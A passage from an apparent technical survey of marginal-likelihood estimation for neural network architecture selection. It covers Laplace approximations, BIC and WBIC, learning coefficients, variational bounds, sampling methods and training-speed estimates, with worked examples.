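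This computation needs a lot of memory for image datasets. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) report in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* that the matrix $JJ^\top$, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel, takes 2.9 terabytes for MNIST and 13.1 exabytes for ImageNet. They computed its log-determinant for a ResNet-50 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, where the matrix has 500,000 rows.

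| Method | Error | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, moving blocks between disk and memory | 0% | 8.8 days | $364 |
| Random probing (stochastic Lanczos quadrature) | 55% | 1.8 days | $83 |
| Extrapolation from 5,000 images | 0.02% | 1.5 hours | $4 |

The extrapolation relies on the determinant following a power law as the number of images grows. If the log-determinant were a million, even an error of 0.02% would shift the log marginal likelihood by 100. However, Ameli and colleagues worked with the kernel alone, whose smallest eigenvalues are so tiny that rounding errors distort them. The Laplace estimate adds the identity matrix, so no eigenvalue can fall below one, which should make the calculation more numerically stable.

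### Kronecker factors and diagonals

Most implementations ignore some of the interactions between weights. Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) drops the interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. It then simplifies each block. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example is the signal arriving from the layers above multiplied by the layer's input. The exact block averages, over examples, a product of two small matrices, one for the signal and one for the input. KFAC multiplies the averages instead. If the two small matrices have eigenvalues $q_i$ and $s_j$, with a suitable scaling for the number of examples, the determinant for layer $l$ is

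$$\prod_{i,j}\left(q_i s_j + \alpha_l\right).$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has $10^{12}$ entries, but the two factors together have only two million. Once the factors' eigenvalues are known, changing the prior precision $\alpha_l$ requires almost no further computation.

Optimisers that use KFAC usually add $\sqrt{\alpha_l}$ to each factor separately, which is called damping. This turns $q s + \alpha$ into $q s + \alpha + \sqrt{\alpha}\,(q + s)$, which is always larger. With $q = s = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it gives 1.21 instead of 1.01. This lowers the estimated log marginal likelihood by 0.09 per weight, or about 90,000 for a million such weights. When Immer and colleagues used the damped version to set prior strengths during training, the accuracy of a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) fell from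 89.8% to 84.1%.

The crudest option keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, so the determinant is the product of its $d$ diagonal entries. With the empirical Fisher, finding the diagonal takes about as much compute as one pass through the training data.

| Curvature | Matrix to factorise | Rows for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full GGN | weights × weights | 23 million |
| GGN through the determinant identity | (examples × outputs) squared | 500,000 |
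| Empirical Fisher through the identity | examples × examples | 50,000 |
| KFAC | two per layer | usually up to a few thousand |
| Diagonal | none | none |

Dropping interactions can only lower the estimated marginal likelihood, because the determinant of a positive definite matrix is never larger than the product of its diagonal entries or of the determinants of its diagonal blocks. Suppose two weights multiply nearly identical inputs, so the data determine their sum but not their difference. With a prior precision of 1 and a curvature of 100 for each weight, the true determinant is 201 and the diagonal version gives 10,201. The penalty rises from 2.7 to 4.6 because the diagonal version treats both weights as determined by the data.

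Lotfi and colleagues object that Laplace's method heavily penalises models with many weights, even simple ones. This is only partly true with the full matrix, because directions in weight space that the data don't determine add no penalty. The objection is much stronger with a diagonal matrix, since large networks have many weights that the data determine only in combination.

The choice of approximation also changes the margin between architectures. On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a ResNet, which adds connections that skip over layers. The ResNet's log marginal likelihood was higher by 0.25 per image under KFAC and by 0.48 under the diagonal empirical Fisher. Over 50,000 images, these margins give log Bayes factors of about 12,500 and 24,000 respectively. Part of the difference arises because each approximation also set the networks' prior strengths.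 Both approximations ranked the architectures in the same order, but the size of such a Bayes factor is not reliable enough to interpret, and one network's KFAC estimate is not comparable with another's diagonal one.

### One peak out of many

Even an exact Hessian describes only one peak. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with data drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\sin w$ and variance 1, where the prior on $w$ is uniform between $-a$ and $a$. Write $\ell(w)$ for the likelihood. The prior density is $1/2a$ everywhere in the range, so the marginal likelihood is

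$$p(D) = \frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a} \ell(w)\, dw .$$

The likelihood depends on $w$ only through $\sin w$, so it repeats every $2\pi$. If $a$ is a multiple of $\pi$, the range contains exactly $a/\pi$ full periods, each with the same area $A$. The integral is then $Aa/\pi$, and the marginal likelihood is $A/(2\pi)$, which doesn't depend on $a$. For other values of $a$, the marginal likelihood varies a little around $A/(2\pi)$.

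Laplace's method picks one peak $\hat w$ with curvature $h$ and returns

$$\frac{1}{2a}\;\ell(\hat w)\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{h}} ,$$

which falls as $1/a$. Suppose 100 observations have an average of 0.5. Relative to the height of the peak, the true marginal likelihood is about 0.093 for both $a = \pi$ and $a = 10\pi$. The one-peak estimate is 0.046 in the narrower range, which contains two peaks, and 0.0046 in the wider one, which contains twenty. Anyone choosing $a$ by this estimate would pick a range that is too narrow, because the method counts the cost of a wider prior but none of the extra solutions it includes.

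Some of a network's posterior peaks are exact copies of one another, because reordering the hidden units in a layer or reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function. Bishop's network with four tanh units therefore has $4! \times 2^4 = 384$ equivalent versions of every peak, and a network with eight such units has about 10.3 million. Multiplying each estimate by its number of copies shifts the Bayes factor by a factor of 26,880 in favour of the wider network, which is enough to overturn many comparisons between small networks. The correction is valid only if the copies don't overlap, but they do when some units are nearly redundant. There is no such formula for counting peaks that correspond to different functions, and no practical way to find them all.

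### Coordinates matter here too

Unlike the exact marginal likelihood, Laplace's estimate changes with the coordinates. In the earlier example of 10 trials with 2 successes, the probability of one particular sequence of results is exactly $1/495$, or 0.00202. Working with the success rate $p$, the peak is at 0.20, where the height is 0.00671 and the curvature is 62.5. The estimate is

$$0.00671 \times \sqrt{2\pi/62.5} \approx 0.00213 .$$

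In log-odds, the peak is at $p = 0.25$, with height 0.00117 and curvature 2.25, which gives an estimate of 0.00196. This is 3% too low, while the earlier estimate is 5% too high.

This hardly matters for a single unknown, but errors multiply across weights. With 1,000 independent copies of the problem, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about $e^{82}$, far beyond any threshold for "very strong" evidence, even though both are for the same model. Networks normally use one conventional set of coordinates, which hides the problem when the candidate models are similar. It's less clear that the errors cancel when the candidates differ in depth or activation function.

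### Weights that are not at a peak

The derivation dropped the first-order term because the slope is zero at the MAP estimate, but training usually stops somewhere else. If the gradient of the objective at the final weights is $g$, keeping the term adds

$$\tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g$$

to the estimate. For a quadratic hill, this is the amount by which the log-joint at the top exceeds its value at the stopping point. If 1,000 well-determined weights each stop half a posterior standard deviation from their best values, the correction is 125. Immer and colleagues tried including it while tuning prior strengths during training and got worse results. They suspect that it implicitly moves the weights by a full Newton step, the jump that would land exactly on the top of a quadratic hill, and such jumps typically diverge in networks.

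Antorán and colleagues instead change the model being measured. Their method, linearised Laplace, builds on earlier work and replaces the network $f$ near the trained weights $w_0$ with its tangent:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(w, x) = f(w_0, x) + J(x)\,(w - w_0) .$$

The tangent model is linear in $w$, so with a standard loss and an L2 penalty its objective is bowl-shaped and has exactly one minimum, $w_\star$, even if training stopped early. They find that minimum, evaluate the size penalty there and keep the curvature from $w_0$:

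$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w_\star\rVert^2 - \frac12 \log\det\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, J^\top L J + I\right) + \text{constant} .$$

They alternate between finding $w_\star$ and choosing the prior precision that maximises this expression. The network's weights and its central predictions don't change. The constant doesn't affect the choice of precision, but it contains the fit to the data, so anyone comparing architectures has to add it back.

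Ignoring the slope made the predictions worse. For a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, the test log-loss (lower is better) was 0.57 with the usual estimate and 0.19 with the corrected one. A simplified variant of the corrected estimate reached 0.11. All three versions had the same central predictions and differed only in their uncertainty, so the test evaluates the choice of prior precision and doesn't show whether the corrected estimate ranks architectures better. Training for longer didn't remove the problem. In a smaller network, the predictions from the two estimates moved further apart as training went on.

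Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, asked why the uncorrected estimate often works anyway for adjusting prior strengths during training. For regression with Gaussian noise, the tangent model is linear-Gaussian, so its marginal likelihood has an exact formula. Lin and colleagues proved that the uncorrected Laplace estimate, with the GGN as its Hessian, is a lower bound on that exact value. The two are equal when the network's weights are also the tangent model's MAP estimate, in which case the weights are at a peak of the network's own posterior.

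They then trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on five small regression data sets. The network's weights ended up close to the tangent model's MAP estimate when they tuned the prior and noise levels during training, but not when they kept those levels fixed. The corrected estimate, though a tighter bound, made training less stable and gave the worst results of any method on two of the five data sets. Both estimates peaked very early in training, before the test error reached its lowest point, so a high value partway through a run is a poor guide to the finished network.

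This result is only weak support for comparing architectures. Lower bounds on two marginal likelihoods don't bound their ratio, because one bound may be looser than the other. The tangent model also takes its features, the entries of $J$, from weights already trained on the same data. Its marginal likelihood is computed with those features fixed, so it includes no penalty for learning them. This seems a serious limitation if the point of adding layers is to learn better features.

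### Normalisation layers

As argued earlier, the objective has no minimum for networks with batch normalisation, so Laplace's method has no peak to expand around. Antorán and colleagues note that the length of the normalised weights when training stops depends on the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Halving this length leaves the function unchanged but quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. With a fixed prior precision, this adds about 0.69 to the penalty for every well-determined weight, or 690,000 for a million of them. Two runs of the same architecture with different learning rates can therefore give very different estimates of the marginal likelihood.

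Antorán and colleagues fix this by giving each group of normalised weights its own prior precision, chosen to maximise the estimate. If the weights shrink by half, the best precision for that group quadruples, and the two changes cancel exactly. A precision shared with the other layers can't adjust in this way. Separate precisions greatly helped a network that reconstructs images from scans, but hardly changed the ResNet-50 result with batch normalisation. Immer and colleagues avoided the issue by using ResNets without batch normalisation.

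### Software and scale in 2025 and 2026

Two open-source packages cover most uses. The older, introduced by *Laplace Redux*, works with PyTorch. According to its GitHub page, it can be applied to whole networks, subnetworks or last layers, and it can estimate the marginal likelihood. As of October 2025, the open-source directory Ecosyste.ms listed its last code change as April 2025. The package's page on PyPI, the Python package index, advises users to experiment with settings such as the curvature structure and the method for tuning the prior. This is reasonable advice for improving predictions, but the Laplace estimate of a network's marginal likelihood also depends on these settings.

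The newer package, laplax, is for JAX, another framework for numerical computing. It stores the curvature matrix only if the user asks for it. Otherwise it computes the matrix's product with any given vector, and builds full, diagonal or low-rank versions from such products. Weber and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a version that did not yet include Kronecker factors. A low-rank version keeps only the largest eigenvalues and treats the rest as zero, which makes the determinant too small and the marginal likelihood too large, the opposite of the error from a diagonal matrix. Neglecting a million directions, each with a tenth of the prior's curvature, would add about 48,000 to the log marginal likelihood.

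Weber and colleagues tested the options with a small network on noisy samples of a sine wave. When they chose the settings by marginal likelihood and predicted with the linearised network, the negative log-likelihood ranged from 0.48 to 2.24, depending on the curvature approximation and the search method. With a diagonal matrix, a grid search over the prior precision alone gave 0.77, while gradient descent on both the precision and the noise level gave 2.24. This is one toy problem, but it is small enough that a lack of computing power can't explain the differences.

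Recent work mostly uses Laplace approximations to estimate uncertainty in predictions, not to compare models. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the plain Laplace approximation is known to underfit severely, which is one reason to predict with the linearised network. *VOLTA* (2026) describes newer methods that extend linearised Laplace to larger models, including one that scales to vision transformers and one that uses a second network to avoid computing the Jacobian explicitly. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses pretrained weights in place of the MAP estimate and describes the result as a pragmatic local estimate around one solution.

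According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the most practical variants apply the method only to the last layer. This is a sensible way to save computation for prediction, and the GGN equals the Hessian there. But it ignores most of what matters for choosing an architecture, because it treats every earlier layer as a fixed function. Two networks with the same final width therefore get a similar kind of penalty whether they have five layers or fifty, however much the data had to determine in the earlier layers.

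*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuned language models, describes applying Laplace's method to low-rank adapters, small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model. The prior covers only the adapter's weights, and a Kronecker-factored Fisher matrix approximates the curvature. The Gaussian is centred on the maximum-likelihood weights, which are not a peak of the posterior once there is a prior. A marginal likelihood computed this way could help to choose between adapters of different sizes, but not to decide whether the frozen model should have had more layers.

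## Other estimates: information criteria, variational bounds, sampling and training speed

Laplace's method needs the curvature of the loss in every direction and covers only one peak of the posterior. Other methods avoid one or both of these problems. Some, including the criterion that Polson and colleagues proposed in 2015, do not estimate the marginal likelihood.

### The 2015 criterion

Polson and colleagues score an architecture by

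$$\mathrm{IC} = -2\log p(y \mid \hat y) + c \cdot \mathrm{df}, \qquad \mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the trained network's output for example $i$, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $c$ is the price of a degree of freedom (df). The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with complexity, so lower is better. Their text gives the win to the highest value, which would reward networks for fitting badly and being complicated.

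The covariance measures how closely each fitted value follows the noise in its own observation. A model that ignores the data has zero degrees of freedom, one that reproduces every observation has $N$, and ordinary linear regression has one per coefficient. Training error is too optimistic for the same reason. If the same inputs produced a fresh set of outputs, the expected squared error on them would exceed the training error by $2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$. Polson and colleagues combine this with a 1981 formula by Charles Stein, which replaces the covariance with a derivative:

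$$\mathrm{df} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_i}\right], \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\sum_i \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_i}.$$

With Gaussian noise and $c = 2$, the criterion therefore estimates predictive risk, the expected error on new outputs. The example of ten observations with an average of 0.8 shows how far this estimate can be from a marginal likelihood. The criterion below is model 1's value minus that of model 0, which fixes the mean at zero, so a negative result favours model 1.

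| Prior width $\tau$ | Degrees of freedom | Criterion, $c = 2$ | Bayes factor for model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | −4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −4.4 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −4.4 | 0.08 |

Model 1 scores better on the criterion at every width, because the fitted values hardly change with $\tau$. That is fine for predicting an eleventh observation. But it means that the only formula in the 2015 paper's section on architecture design doesn't compute the Bayesian model comparison that the section's opening sentence describes.

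The criterion is also harder to compute than it looks. Polson and colleagues suggest getting $\partial \hat y/\partial y$ from the chain rule through the layers. That gives the response of the output to the inputs and weights, but an observed output $y_i$ affects $\hat y_i$ only by changing the weights that training finds. Working out that change requires the inverse Hessian. Under the Gauss-Newton approximation the answer is

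$$\mathrm{df} = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{g_i}{g_i + \alpha},$$

with the same eigenvalues $g_i$ that Laplace's method uses. Stein's formula also assumes Gaussian noise, which rules out category labels, and fitted values that move smoothly when an observation moves. Retraining a network on slightly different data may land in a different minimum.

### BIC and a million weights

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does approximate the marginal likelihood, and its derivation starts from Laplace's method. Suppose that the data determine every weight, so that each eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of examples, $g_i = N c_i$. The curvature penalty is then

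$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(1 + \frac{N c_i}{\alpha}\right) \approx \frac{d}{2}\log N + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\frac{c_i}{\alpha}.$$

As Lotfi and colleagues explain, BIC keeps only the terms that grow with $N$:

$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w, M) - \frac{d}{2}\log N .$$

Multiplying by −2 gives the 2015 formula with $c = \log N$ and one degree of freedom per weight. BIC takes very little compute because it needs only the best likelihood and a count of the weights, but it does not depend on the prior. For the ten observations, it implies a Bayes factor of 7.8 for every value of $\tau$. That is near the true value of 5.5 when $\tau = 1$, but about a hundred times too high when $\tau = 100$.

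For a large network, the penalty swamps everything else. With a million weights and 50,000 examples it is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2}\times\log 50{,}000 \approx 5.4 \text{ million nats},$$

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. Uniform guessing among ten classes has a log-likelihood of $-50{,}000 \log 10$, or about −115,000 nats, and no network can do better than zero. So the most that a million weights can earn is 115,000 nats, 47 times less than they cost. Even a perfect classifier loses to uniform guessing once it has more than about 21,300 weights. Lotfi and colleagues observe that BIC in practice tends to prefer models that are too flexible, but that can't be true at this scale.

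The derivation fails at its first step. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues. At least 550,000 of the million directions in parameter space therefore add no penalty under Laplace's method, whereas BIC adds 5.4 nats for each of them.

Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, study a replacement for models with more weights than examples. The interpolating information criterion assumes that the model fits the training data exactly. For a linear model with input matrix $X$ and a Gaussian prior, the marginal likelihood without noise is a Gaussian density in $N$ dimensions, whatever the number of weights. Choosing the prior variance that maximises it gives, up to a constant,

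$$2\log\lVert\theta^*\rVert + \frac1N\log\det\left(XX^\top\right) - \log N ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the smallest set of weights that fits the data. Lower is better, and no term counts weights. Hu and Hodgkinson tested the idea on linear models with random Fourier features and polynomials. For deep networks, an exact fit is a reasonable assumption on many image benchmarks, but not for a language model trained on far more text than it can memorise.

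### Posteriors that never become Gaussian

A posterior usually gets closer to a Gaussian as the amount of data grows, but the posteriors of many networks don't. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and as singular otherwise. Networks are singular because many weight settings compute the same function.

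A spare hidden unit with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$ contributes $abx$ to the output. If the right contribution is zero, the best settings are those with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, which form a cross in the $(a, b)$ plane. With more data, the region of good settings around the cross gets thinner, but it never becomes an ellipse.

This changes the penalty. Suppose the excess loss per example is $\frac12 a^2b^2$ and the prior is uniform for both weights between −1 and 1. The average of $\exp(-\frac{N}{2}a^2b^2)$ over the prior is approximately

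$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2N}}\left(\tfrac12\log N + 0.64\right).$$

For $N = 50{,}000$ this is 0.034, a penalty of 3.4 nats. BIC charges $\log N = 10.8$ nats for the same two weights.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such cases in general. The key quantity is how fast the prior probability of having an excess loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A regular model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. In the example $\lambda$ is 1/2, although there are two weights. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) shows that the negative log marginal likelihood grows as

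$$-\log p(D \mid M) \approx N L(w_0) + \lambda \log N ,$$

where $L(w_0)$ is the average loss at the best weights. This is BIC with $d/2$ replaced by $\lambda$.

Finding $\lambda$ exactly takes algebraic geometry, but Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, doesn't require knowing $\lambda$. It raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which weakens the influence of the data. Let $Z(\beta)$ be the resulting normalising constant, so that $Z(1)$ is the marginal likelihood. For large $N$, $-\log Z(\beta)$ is roughly $\beta N L(w_0) + \lambda\log(\beta N)$. Its slope in $\beta$, roughly $N L(w_0) + \lambda/\beta$, equals the average total loss of weights sampled from the weakened posterior. At $\beta = 1/\log N$ the slope is roughly $N L(w_0) + \lambda\log N$, which is also the approximation to $-\log Z(1)$, so a single sampling run at that $\beta$ estimates the marginal likelihood. With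 50,000 examples, each example gets about 9% of its usual weight.

WBIC relies on $N$ being large, and how large depends on the model. Friel, McKeone and Oates (2016), in *Discussion of: "A Bayesian information criterion for singular models"*, found that WBIC tended to overestimate the marginal likelihood of Gaussian mixtures, another family of singular models, especially on small samples. They also warn that it can be sensitive to the prior. Hu and Hodgkinson object that the theory assumes the amount of data goes to infinity while the model stays small, which is the wrong limit for a network with more weights than examples. This objection seems to me the more serious one for networks, because longer sampling can't fix it.

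### Measuring the learning coefficient

The same formula gives an estimate of $\lambda$ itself. Subtract the loss at the trained weights $\hat w$ and rearrange:

$$\hat\lambda = \beta N\left(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L(w)] - L(\hat w)\right).$$

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, made this practical by sampling only near the trained weights, using noisy gradient steps on batches of data, so the result describes one minimum and not the whole posterior. They applied it to image networks, transformer language models and deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Theory gives the correct value for deep linear networks, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports close agreement with it for networks of up to 100 million weights.

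Agreement is harder to check elsewhere because the known coefficients are mostly for linear and three-layer networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists these cases and adds upper bounds for three-layer networks with smooth activation functions. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, computes the coefficient for polynomial networks at certain singular points. It equals half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. If the only symmetries were one rescaling per hidden unit, a network with a million weights and 2,000 hidden units would have a coefficient of 499,000, compared with 500,000 under BIC. Singularity alone therefore doesn't make the penalty small, and a large reduction requires redundancy of the kind in the spare-unit example.

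*From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers on deep linear networks of 100,000 to 100 million weights and finds that those with adaptive step sizes, such as versions of Adam with added noise, do best. For more general settings of the weights, the benchmark stops at about 10,000 weights because computing the true coefficient takes too much computation beyond that. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the usual sampler has no guarantee of converging, and that calibrating its settings without known answers takes a lot of work. Converting $\hat\lambda$ to a log marginal likelihood also multiplies its error by the log of the number of examples. If the true coefficient were 10,000, a 1% error would shift the log marginal likelihood by about 1,080 nats at 50,000 examples.

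For this reason most recent papers use the coefficient to study a network during or after training, and few use it to choose between architectures. *Patterning* (2026) describes it as determining which of several solutions with equal loss the posterior favours. With 50,000 examples, the posterior favours a solution whose coefficient is lower by 10 by 108 nats. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the theory to how much one can compress language models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, for example by rounding the weights.

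### A lower bound from variational inference

Variational inference, which came up earlier as an interpretation of dropout, also gives a bound on the marginal likelihood. Any distribution $q(w)$ over the weights satisfies

$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\Vert\, p(w)\right)}_{\text{lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\Vert\, p(w \mid D)\right).$$

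The last term is the distance from $q$ to the true posterior. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Training adjusts $q$ to raise this bound, which is exact if $q$ equals the posterior.

In networks, $q$ is usually a separate Gaussian for every weight, which doubles the number of values to train. Lotfi and colleagues see advantages over Laplace's method, since the bound depends on the average performance of samples from $q$, not just on the curvature at one point, and allows shapes other than a Gaussian. But fitting $q$ takes many passes through the data, whereas Laplace's method works on an already trained network.

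Separate Gaussians can't express a constraint on a combination of weights. In the earlier example, the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference. Each weight has a true posterior standard deviation of 0.71, but the best separate Gaussians have standard deviations of only 0.10. The bound is 1.96 nats too low, the same error that a diagonal Hessian makes in Laplace's method.

Using a separate Gaussian for each weight leads to underfitting in a network with a million weights. On 50,000 images with ten classes, the bound can beat uniform guessing only if its KL term stays below 115,000 nats, or 0.115 per weight. If every weight used an equal share, its standard deviation could be no smaller than 68% of the prior's, and a network with that much noise in every weight would have trouble fitting anything precisely. The exact posterior faces the same limit on its KL term, but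 it can determine the few combinations of weights that matter while leaving the individual weights uncertain. With separate Gaussians, the network must either fit less well or do without some of its weights, so training pushes many weights back to the prior.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin found that variational methods were the least accurate of the seven they compared. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, likewise judge that the variational bounds practical to compute for deep networks are too loose for choosing between models. The looseness probably differs across architectures, since larger networks have more weights that the data determine only jointly.

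### Sampling from prior to posterior

Random draws from the prior miss the weights that fit, and draws from the posterior say nothing about how much of the prior they occupy. Sampling methods bridge the two with intermediate distributions. Thermodynamic integration uses the weakened posteriors from WBIC, but follows the whole path. Since the slope of $\log Z(\beta)$ is the average log-likelihood at $\beta$, and $Z(0) = 1$,

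$$\log p(D) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] d\beta .$$

One samples at a series of values of $\beta$, averages the log-likelihood at each, and adds up the area under the resulting curve. The formula is exact, but the curve can be very steep. For the ten observations with $\tau = 100$, the average log-likelihood relative to model 0 changes with $\beta$ as follows.

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
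|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | −50,000 | −492 | −47 | −1.8 | 2.7 |

The first 1% of the path contributes −3.42 to the total, and the remaining 99% contributes +0.87, so errors near the prior affect the result most. Grzegorczyk, Aderhold and Husmeier (2017), in *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration*, warn that when two complex models differ in only a few parameters, this sampling error can exceed the difference between them. They use a path that runs directly from one model's posterior to the other's, which avoids the prior, and report much lower variance on regression models and a model of a biological pathway.

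Annealed importance sampling also uses the weakened posteriors. Each run starts from a random draw from the prior and moves through them one at a time, at each step multiplying a running weight by the likelihood raised to the increase in $\beta$. The average of the final weights over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) explains that thermodynamic integration in effect takes a geometric average of the same weights, while annealed importance sampling takes an arithmetic one. *Towards Improved Learning in Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses annealed importance sampling as the reference for judging estimates that need less computation. It uses three runs of 8,000 steps each, with half of the steps at values of $\beta$ below 1/16.

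That is feasible for a Gaussian process, but in a large network every exact step needs a pass through all the data. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run of Izmailov and colleagues, despite its heavy computation, covered only $\beta = 1$. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues called the use of mini-batch gradients in these methods an open problem and wrote that nobody had yet successfully estimated marginal likelihoods this way for models with millions of weights.

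*Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019) uses thermodynamic integration over the weights to compare a network with three hidden layers to one with a single hidden layer. It also mentions that annealed importance sampling has worked on Boltzmann machines, deep belief nets and deep generative models. In those cases, the method integrates over the states of hidden units while the trained weights stay fixed, so they are not evidence that it can integrate over weights at the same scale.

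Nested sampling turns the integral into a one-dimensional one. Let $X$ be the share of the prior's probability held by weights whose likelihood is above some threshold, and let $\mathcal{L}(X)$ be that threshold. Then

$$p(D) = \int_0^1 \mathcal{L}(X)\, dX .$$

The algorithm draws a set of points from the prior, then repeatedly replaces the point with the lowest likelihood by a new draw from the prior with a higher likelihood. With $m$ points, each round shrinks $X$ by a fraction of about $1/m$, so reaching the posterior takes about $m$ times as many rounds as the KL divergence between posterior and prior. For the ten observations with $\tau = 100$, 500 points would need about 2,600 rounds.

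According to *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling*, the number of points, the steps needed to find each replacement and the KL divergence all grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The total computation therefore grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which makes the method infeasible above about 100 parameters. *SunBURST* (2026) puts the limit at 50 to 100. Bishop's network, with 13 weights, is small enough for the method. For a network with a million weights, multiplying a million points by a million steps per replacement and a KL divergence of 100,000 nats gives $10^{17}$ evaluations of the whole training set.

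### Training speed as an estimate

Lyle and colleagues avoid the integral by reading the marginal likelihood as a sum of predictions, each made from the posterior given the earlier data. If a draw from each posterior is available, the sum of their log-likelihoods gives a lower bound:

$$\log p(D) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w \mid D_{<i})}\left[\log p(D_i \mid w)\right].$$

The estimate is the sum of the losses on each example $i$, measured after training on the first $i-1$ examples. A model that learns quickly has a small total. If the parameters are drawn from the posterior at each step, the expected total exceeds the negative log marginal likelihood by the sum of the KL divergences from each posterior to the next. Averaging the predictions of several draws narrows this gap.

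The theory holds for linear models and for infinitely wide networks, where training from a random start can produce exact posterior draws. In a test with 30 input features, only the first 15 of them informative, the bound and the true marginal likelihood both selected the model with those 15. But the bound can be very loose under a vague prior. With $\tau = 100$, the true log predictive probability of the first of the ten observations, relative to model 0, is −4.3, while the estimate from a single prior draw averages −5,000.

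For ordinary networks, Lyle and colleagues replaced the posterior draws with the weights during stochastic gradient descent and summed the batch losses. On FashionMNIST, small convolutional networks with a lower sum also had a lower test loss. Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, used this sum to search through thousands of architectures, which takes no computation beyond the training already under way. Within the first half of the training budget, the sum ranked architectures better than early validation accuracy and the other low-compute methods they tried.

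One experiment started from a large network that contained all the candidates as parts. Each candidate inherited its weights from this network and trained on 100 further batches. In a benchmark set of CIFAR-10 architectures, the rank correlation with accuracy after full training was 0.70 for summed losses and 0.44 for validation accuracy. The top ten architectures averaged 92.7% accuracy when ranked by summed losses and 91.5% when ranked by validation accuracy. In a larger search space, the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.11.

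The best variants of Ru and colleagues' training-speed estimate have little to do with a marginal likelihood. They found that early losses were the least useful, and recommend either a running average that favours recent passes through the data or the sum over the latest pass alone. By then the network has already seen every example, so the losses no longer measure how well it predicts unseen data. The estimate gets worse when networks start to overfit and their losses approach zero, and all candidates must use the same training settings. Ru and colleagues call validation accuracy after full training the gold standard.

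The ICLR blog post *On Bayesian Model Selection* notes another departure from the theory, in that each loss comes from one setting of the weights rather than a posterior average. It also describes a case where the losses do predict performance on unseen data. When a language model trains on its text only once, the loss on each batch is computed before the model is updated on that batch, so the average loss over recent batches is a good estimate of validation loss.

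Lyle and colleagues also claimed more broadly that models that train faster have a higher marginal likelihood. They defined training speed as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior. Lotfi and colleagues refuted the claim using a Gaussian with an unknown mean. A model with a vague prior adapts to the data almost at once, but its first predictions are so poor that its marginal likelihood can be lower than a slower model's.

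The ten observations can reproduce the effect. One of Lotfi and colleagues' priors is confident and wrong, with mean 2 and variance 0.07. After ten observations, its posterior mean is still 1.51, whereas the posterior mean under the vague prior, with $\tau = 100$, is close to the data from the first observation and ends at 0.80. The vague model gives an eleventh observation of 0.8 a density of 0.38 and the confident model gives it 0.31, but the Bayes factor favours the confident model by 3.5 to 1.

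The claim is true if training speed means the whole area under the curve of Bayesian predictive losses, because that area is by definition the negative log marginal likelihood. It is false if speed means how soon the predictions become good, which is the usual meaning and what someone choosing a network to train would want to know.

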